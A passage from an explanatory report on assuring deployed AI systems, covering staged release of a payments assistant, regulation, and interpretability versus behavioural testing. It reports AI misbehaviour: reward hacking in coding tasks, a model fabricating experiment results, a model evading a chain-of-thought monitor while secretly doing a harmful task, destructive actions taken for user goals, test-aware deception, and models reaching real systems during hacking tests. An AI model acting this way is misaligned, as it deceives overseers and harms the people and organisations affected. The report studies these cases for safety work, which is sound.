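The formula also assumes that failures are independent, but an attack that works on one customer may work on many. In the earlier example, thirty transfers of 490 dollars to one new account caused a total loss of 14,700 dollars. A second cap can cover all customers together. If the gate holds any payment that would take a new recipient's total from all customers above 2,000 dollars in a day, it stops the fifth transfer and all later ones, and the loss is 1,960 dollars.

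After general release, stopping at the first wrong payment no longer makes sense. At 100,000 transfers a day, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 produces one wrong payment a day on average. At that rate, five or more in a day would happen by chance only about once in nine months, so five is a reasonable trigger. The response should automatically return the assistant to approval mode instead of switching it off, because switching it off could cause customers who depend on it to miss a rent or electricity payment.

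### Why an update partly resets the evidence

The 300,000 correct transfers are evidence about the version that made them. If the vendor replaces the model, the new version may have a different failure rate, even if it scores better on every published benchmark. A change to the assistant's instructions or tools can also alter the failure rate.

Some of the evidence remains valid. The spending cap works the same way whichever model proposes the payment, but the judge that looks for personal data may score messages less accurately if a new model words them differently.

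The company can recover part of the rest by running both versions on past invoices. If they propose the same payment for 29,940 of 30,000 invoices that the old version handled correctly, staff have to check only the other 60. If the new version is right on all 60, it matches the old version's record on these invoices. But a replay covers only situations that have already occurred, and differences between the simulated and real software can distort the results, as they did in OpenAI's deployment simulations. The company should therefore give the new version to a small share of customers first, though it need not go back to read-only access.

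Medical device regulators have had to decide which software updates need a new review. In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. For software that looks for tumours in scans, the plan would describe the intended changes, such as retraining on images from a new type of scanner. It would also assess the risks and set out how the manufacturer will test each change, including the results needed to pass. If the Food and Drug Administration authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but anything outside the plan may need one.

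This saves time without letting the manufacturer choose the test after seeing the result. The payments company could adopt a similar plan for changes to its instructions or for minor model updates. It works less well when a vendor replaces a general-purpose model, because nobody can list in advance everything that might change.

### Withdrawal

To withdraw the assistant, the company has to cancel its credentials, deal with any payments it has scheduled and keep the logs for later investigation. It also has to find every copy of the assistant. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work involving the family of research models responsible by 23 July. Six days later it found another version from the same family, which had little traffic, and shut that down too. An alarm on any use of the cancelled credentials would help the payments company find a copy it had missed.

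Nobody can withdraw a model whose weights are public. Hosting sites can delete their copies, but people who have downloaded the model can keep using it without the developer's monitoring. A developer can still give outside testers access in stages before publishing the weights, but publication is irreversible, so it calls for much stronger evidence.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act makes several of these controls legal duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or critical infrastructure. Most of the duties are not yet in force. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives their start date as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as these (originally 2 August 2026) and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027). The Commission proposed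 the delay because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready.

Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since August 2026. The most capable models carry additional duties. The table compares these rules with California's SB 53, a state law for the largest AI developers:

| Duty | EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | EU, most capable general-purpose models (in force) | California, largest developers (in force) |
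|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Assess and reduce large-scale risks | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Logging | Record events automatically and keep the logs | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| Human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| Accuracy | Achieve and declare a suitable level | Test the model, including against attacks | No specific duty |
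| Monitoring after release | Follow a written plan | Keep track of serious incidents | No specific duty |
| Incident reporting | Within 15 days, sooner for deaths | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, sooner if lives are in danger |

Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers* gives six months as the minimum time for keeping logs. That may be too short to investigate a slow fraud that customers notice only at the end of the year. The rules on human oversight also require providers to make supervisors aware of automation bias, but a warning may have little effect on someone answering their fiftieth approval prompt.

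Since 2 December 2026, the law has required working safeguards for AI systems that can produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company may not market a system that foreseeably produces such material unless it has "reasonable and adequate" measures to reliably prevent this. The company must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report. The law does not set a maximum miss rate, so regulators and courts will have to decide what counts as adequate.

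The payments assistant would probably not count as high-risk under the AI Act, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing a customer's creditworthiness but not paying invoices. The company could therefore skip nearly every stage of its plan without breaking the Act, though banking and data protection laws would still apply.

Internal use is another gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work in the breach, because OpenAI never put it on the market.

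### Practice in the United States

No federal law in the United States imposes comparable duties on AI systems in general. The risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology is voluntary. Some sectors, such as medical devices, have stricter rules.

California's law is narrower than the AI Act but covers some of what happens before release. The largest developers must send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the law defines reportable incidents narrowly. For example, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in that exposes credentials and private data might not qualify on that ground.

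Much of American practice therefore depends on what companies promise. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is its own policy, which it could relax without outside approval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. According to the report, it is also too early to assess in detail whether the new legal requirements in Europe and California reduce harm.

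## What explaining the model would add

None of the controls described so far requires anyone to know how a model works inside. Some researchers think developers can manage without that knowledge for the next few generations of AI. Others doubt that anyone can justify relying on a powerful system without understanding it. The two groups disagree mainly about how well past behaviour predicts future behaviour and how rare failures have to be.

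### The case for managing without an explanation

*Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay by Anthropic researcher Samuel Bowman, argues for managing without an explanation of the model. Bowman doubts that researchers will understand alignment (how to make a model act as its developers intend) before AI systems first match human experts. The title refers to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutters. Under the proposal, developers train a model and audit it with many methods at once. If they find a warning sign, they look for the approximate cause, rewind the training and try again. They keep monitoring the model after release. With Claude 3.7, for example, Anthropic found that partly trained versions were exploiting loopholes in coding tasks, and partly fixed this by adjusting the training.

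Bowman considers no single method reliable enough, but expects half a dozen good ones to catch dangerous misalignment in any plausible system of this kind. To evade them all, a model would have to plan harm without showing it in its written reasoning or in the internal representations people can read. It would also have to tell real opportunities to do harm from the many artificial ones. Interpretability is therefore one of the bumpers, but Bowman gives up on understanding models deeply enough to argue for their safety with high confidence.

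One weakness of the plan is that each round of retraining favours models that happen to get past the checks. Suppose the checks miss 1 per cent of misaligned models and pass every aligned one. If one training attempt in ten goes wrong, about 1 in 900 of the models that pass will be misaligned. If nine in ten go wrong, it will be about 1 in 12. Both figures assume that retraining doesn't make misaligned models better at evading the checks. Bowman thinks an excellent set of checks might work for thousands of rounds and a poor one for only a handful. Bowman also expects the plan to start failing for systems far better than people at reasoning about AI safety.

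Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a test of a single safeguard, a monitor that read everything the model wrote. Researchers instructed the model to complete a harmful task alongside an ordinary one without alerting the monitor. It succeeded in about 13 per cent of attempts with extended reasoning and 22 per cent without, the highest rates for any model Anthropic has released. The researchers had searched for the prompts that made the model best at avoiding detection.

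Doctors already use some treatments without knowing how they work. The philosopher Alex John London notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Explanations can also mislead, according to *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021). A heat map may show which part of an X-ray influenced a program's diagnosis, but not whether the program responded to a sign of pneumonia or to something irrelevant in the same place. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommend thorough validation instead.

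This is a good argument against demanding an explanation for its own sake, but it applies only partly to language models. Vendors keep replacing their models, whereas next year's aspirin will contain the same compound as the aspirin in the trials. Unlike a tablet, a model might also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

### The case for understanding

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei worries about problems that a model's behaviour might never reveal. Training could produce a model that deceives people, and it would presumably behave well whenever it was observed. Faking its internal computations as well should be much harder. Amodei adds that the debate about such risks remains unsettled because models are opaque, so nobody can catch one reasoning deceitfully. His goal is for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

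Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar demand, based on the engineering of aircraft and nuclear plants. A catastrophic failure in an airliner has to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Testing alone would take around a billion hours, or 115,000 years, to show this, and more than a century even with a thousand copies running at once. If all we know about a system is that it has run for *n* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing is only about 50 per cent.

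Engineers get around this by examining the design. Let *c* be their confidence that the system contains no faults at all, and *x* the chance that a faulty system would get through the *n*-hour test. In a simple version of the calculation, the chance of another 10*n* hours without a failure is

> [*c* + (1 − *c*)*x*¹¹] / [*c* + (1 − *c*)*x*]

The power is 11 because a faulty system would have to get through eleven such periods in all. If *c* is 95 per cent, the result is at least 96 per cent, whatever *x* is. If *c* is 5 per cent, the result could be as low as 9 per cent. Both systems have passed the same test, so the difference comes entirely from what the engineers knew about the design.

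Nobody can supply that prior confidence for a large neural network, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider the necessary understanding infeasible at present. They conclude that engineers should base the case for safety on other parts of the system. A simpler component guards the AI model. If this guard also needs machine learning, for instance to recognise pedestrians, a still simpler component guards it, and so on until the last guard is ordinary software that engineers can examine thoroughly, such as the verified backup controller in an aircraft. The whole system can then be highly dependable even if engineers assume very little about the model.

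Bowman also ends up with layers, but uses them mostly to find out whether the model itself is trustworthy. Bloomfield and Rushby use guards so that the model's trustworthiness matters less. Part of the disagreement is about how safe a system must be. Bloomfield and Rushby note that testing alone might establish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, although even this is demanding. That could be enough for an assistant that drafts emails, but one failure might be too many for the systems that worry Amodei.

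### A signal with different errors

Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team that studies how models work inside, once saw interpretability as the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. By 2025 he had concluded that people were holding it to a lower standard than behavioural tests. A deceptive model could pass such tests, as people rightly point out, but current interpretability tools also miss things, so finding no deception with them does not rule it out. Nanda expects neither approach to be highly reliable against superintelligent systems, and values interpretability as an extra signal whose errors differ from those of other methods.

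If the errors do differ, even a poor signal helps. For example, an audit of behaviour might miss 10 per cent of misaligned models and an internal check 50 per cent. Only 5 per cent would get past both if the misses were independent, but a correlation of 0.2 between the misses would raise that to 8 per cent and remove most of the benefit of adding the internal check.

Nanda (2025), in *White-box Methods for AI Control*, also warns against assuming that a method is more robust because it uses a model's internals, and recommends testing whether it handles unfamiliar cases better. Nanda's team ran this test on sparse autoencoders, which Anthropic had used to find millions of concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet. The team hoped the technique would produce activation probes that worked better on new kinds of data, but the results were disappointing. Nanda describes sparse autoencoders as losing to simple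 linear probes.

### Predicting behaviour in new situations

The email assistant might pass 10,000 tests without sending personal data to a stranger. It may be checking each address against the approved list, or it may only be avoiding addresses at unfamiliar companies. If every stranger in the tests has such an address, both mechanisms give a perfect score. The second, however, could send personal data to a former employee who writes from an old company address. More tests of the same kind would not reveal this danger, but a developer who knew the mechanism could predict it.

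Researchers can already make predictions of this sort for small pieces of behaviour. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An analysis suggested that an internal feature for Texas became active first and led to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This result is evidence for the mechanism because the analysis could have failed the test. But the work took a lot of human effort for one prompt, and the features came from a substitute network trained to imitate the model.

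The same approach can help when a model recognises tests. Anthropic suppressed the internal representations linked to test awareness in one of its Mythos models, and deceptive behaviour increased more than it had in recent earlier models. An ordinary test could not have created that condition. The interpretation is less certain than the effect. As Šekrst and Geld argue about similar experiments, a representation that differs between tests and real use might encode a belief about being tested, or just the artificial style of test prompts.

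Understanding a mechanism is also of limited use for prediction, because a different one may take over in a new situation. A developer might know exactly how the assistant checks addresses and still not know what it does when someone asks it to post a file to a shared folder. To rule out harm, the developer also needs to know that no other mechanism can lead to it.

Some controls depend heavily on predictions about the model, and others don't need them:

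| Control | What has to stay the same in use | What an account of the mechanism could add |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cap on transfers | Correct totals, and no way around the gate | Nothing to the guarantee |
| Backup controller | The physics and the sensors | Little, unless the sensors rely on machine learning |
| Failure rate from tests | The kinds of task, and the model's response to them | Warning of shortcuts and of test awareness |
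| Classifier with a calibrated threshold | The mix of harmful cases | Warning of cases the classifier would miss |
| Chain-of-thought monitor | The link between the text and the computation | A check on whether the text leaves something out |
| Staged release | The step from one stage to the next | Grounds for predicting behaviour with new permissions |

A hard limit, such as a network block, is still only useful if it works. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. A working network block would have prevented all four incidents whatever the models' internal states, and explaining those states would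 not have repaired the block.

### Turning activations into English

In 2026 developers began to use a tool that describes a model's internal state in ordinary sentences, the natural language autoencoder. It consists of two modified copies of the model. The first receives an activation *h*, the list of numbers at one point in the computation, and writes a short description of it. The second has only this description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction *ĥ* comes close to the original. Researchers measure success as the share of variation that the reconstructions recover:

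> 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. The score was about 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models, so the descriptions failed to recover between a fifth and two fifths of the variation, and each tool read only one layer of its model.

Šekrst and Geld object that a description can be good enough to reconstruct an activation without being true. Training only requires the description to identify the activation, much as a catalogue number identifies a library book without describing its plot. Their objection is fair, though researchers can test individual descriptions in other ways. In one case, a description indicated that Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse" in the description, converted the difference between the two descriptions into a change in the activations, and got the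 model to end the line with "mouse" about half the time.

False details are a practical problem too. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that standard training makes the descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but adds more unsupported details. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims by rewarding accurate ones in a short final phase of training. When they used the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also note that running the tool on every token of a long transcript takes too much compute.

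### Interpretability in the release decisions of 2026

Anthropic now uses this tool in its safety assessments before releasing a model. For Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic had another Claude model search transcripts for places where the decoded internal state differed from what Mythos 5.1 had written or done.

In one session, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and offered two strategies. It reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it could not run code. Descriptions of its activations at that point included "never actually ran it in the session" and "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". This suggests the model was not simply confused about what it had done.

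The transcript alone proved that the result was invented, because the session had no tool for running code. The decoded activations added only evidence that the model internally represented the result as invented, and descriptions decoded this way can be wrong. The activations also came from an early snapshot rather than the released model. Most importantly, Anthropic searched transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had already flagged. The search could therefore explain suspicious behaviour, but it couldn't show whether interpretability catches what the monitoring misses, which is the benefit Nanda hopes for.

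Explaining a known failure can still be valuable. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 sometimes took destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internals indicated it was aware that these actions crossed a line. If so, clearer rules alone may not prevent such actions. In another case, decoded activations suggested that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was treating an English-speaking user as Russian. The researchers then found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the answers. This result is strong because they could confirm the cause without relying on the decoding tool.

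It is harder to tell how much such findings affect the decision to release. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that none of the patterns it found inside the model indicated a significant misalignment concern. It did raise its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", but because of the incidents in hacking tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also relies partly on experience with earlier models to argue that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. The report acknowledges that this inference from past behaviour could fail if models recognised tests without this being detected, or if they changed suddenly as they grew.

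According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, interpretability specialists also took part in a new 24-hour period of alignment testing before the model became available internally in agentic tools. But in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company gathers a lot of data on its main risk categories and then decides by feel. Mowshowitz thinks most of the resulting decisions are good. Without stated thresholds, however, outsiders cannot tell whether a different finding from inside the model would have delayed a release.

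### Comparisons with methods that do not look inside

In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, several teams had to discover a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. The teams with interpretability tools won. Nanda welcomed the result but called the comparison somewhat unfair, because researchers had spent a year improving those tools and had put no similar effort into finding hidden goals from the outside. Nanda thought researchers had since worked out how to get the same result without the tool the winners had used.

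More recent comparisons favour the transcript. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave monitors a true account of a model alongside closely matched false ones. A monitor that read the transcript almost always picked out the true account, while monitors that read decoded activations could identify the right conversation but could barely tell the true account from the false ones. The test covered only facts that can be checked against the conversation, which gave the transcript an obvious advantage. It does not show how the methods compare when a model conceals something.

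Predicting behaviour under changed conditions is a harder test of whether internals are useful, and the argument for mechanisms implies that they should help. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several methods based on activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing had similar difficulty when they tried to determine from decoded activations whether a misleading hint had caused a model's wrong answer. Neither longer training nor a better design of the tool improved their results beyond an early level. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. These findings count against present tools more than against the argument for mechanisms, because reading a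 description of one activation differs from tracing a computation and intervening in it.

The tool did better at recovering information that a model has but doesn't report. Bazzani and Mossing asked the small model Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did far better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone. A developer who wants to know what a small model has missed can therefore give the same text to a stronger model, but can't do this for the strongest model they have.
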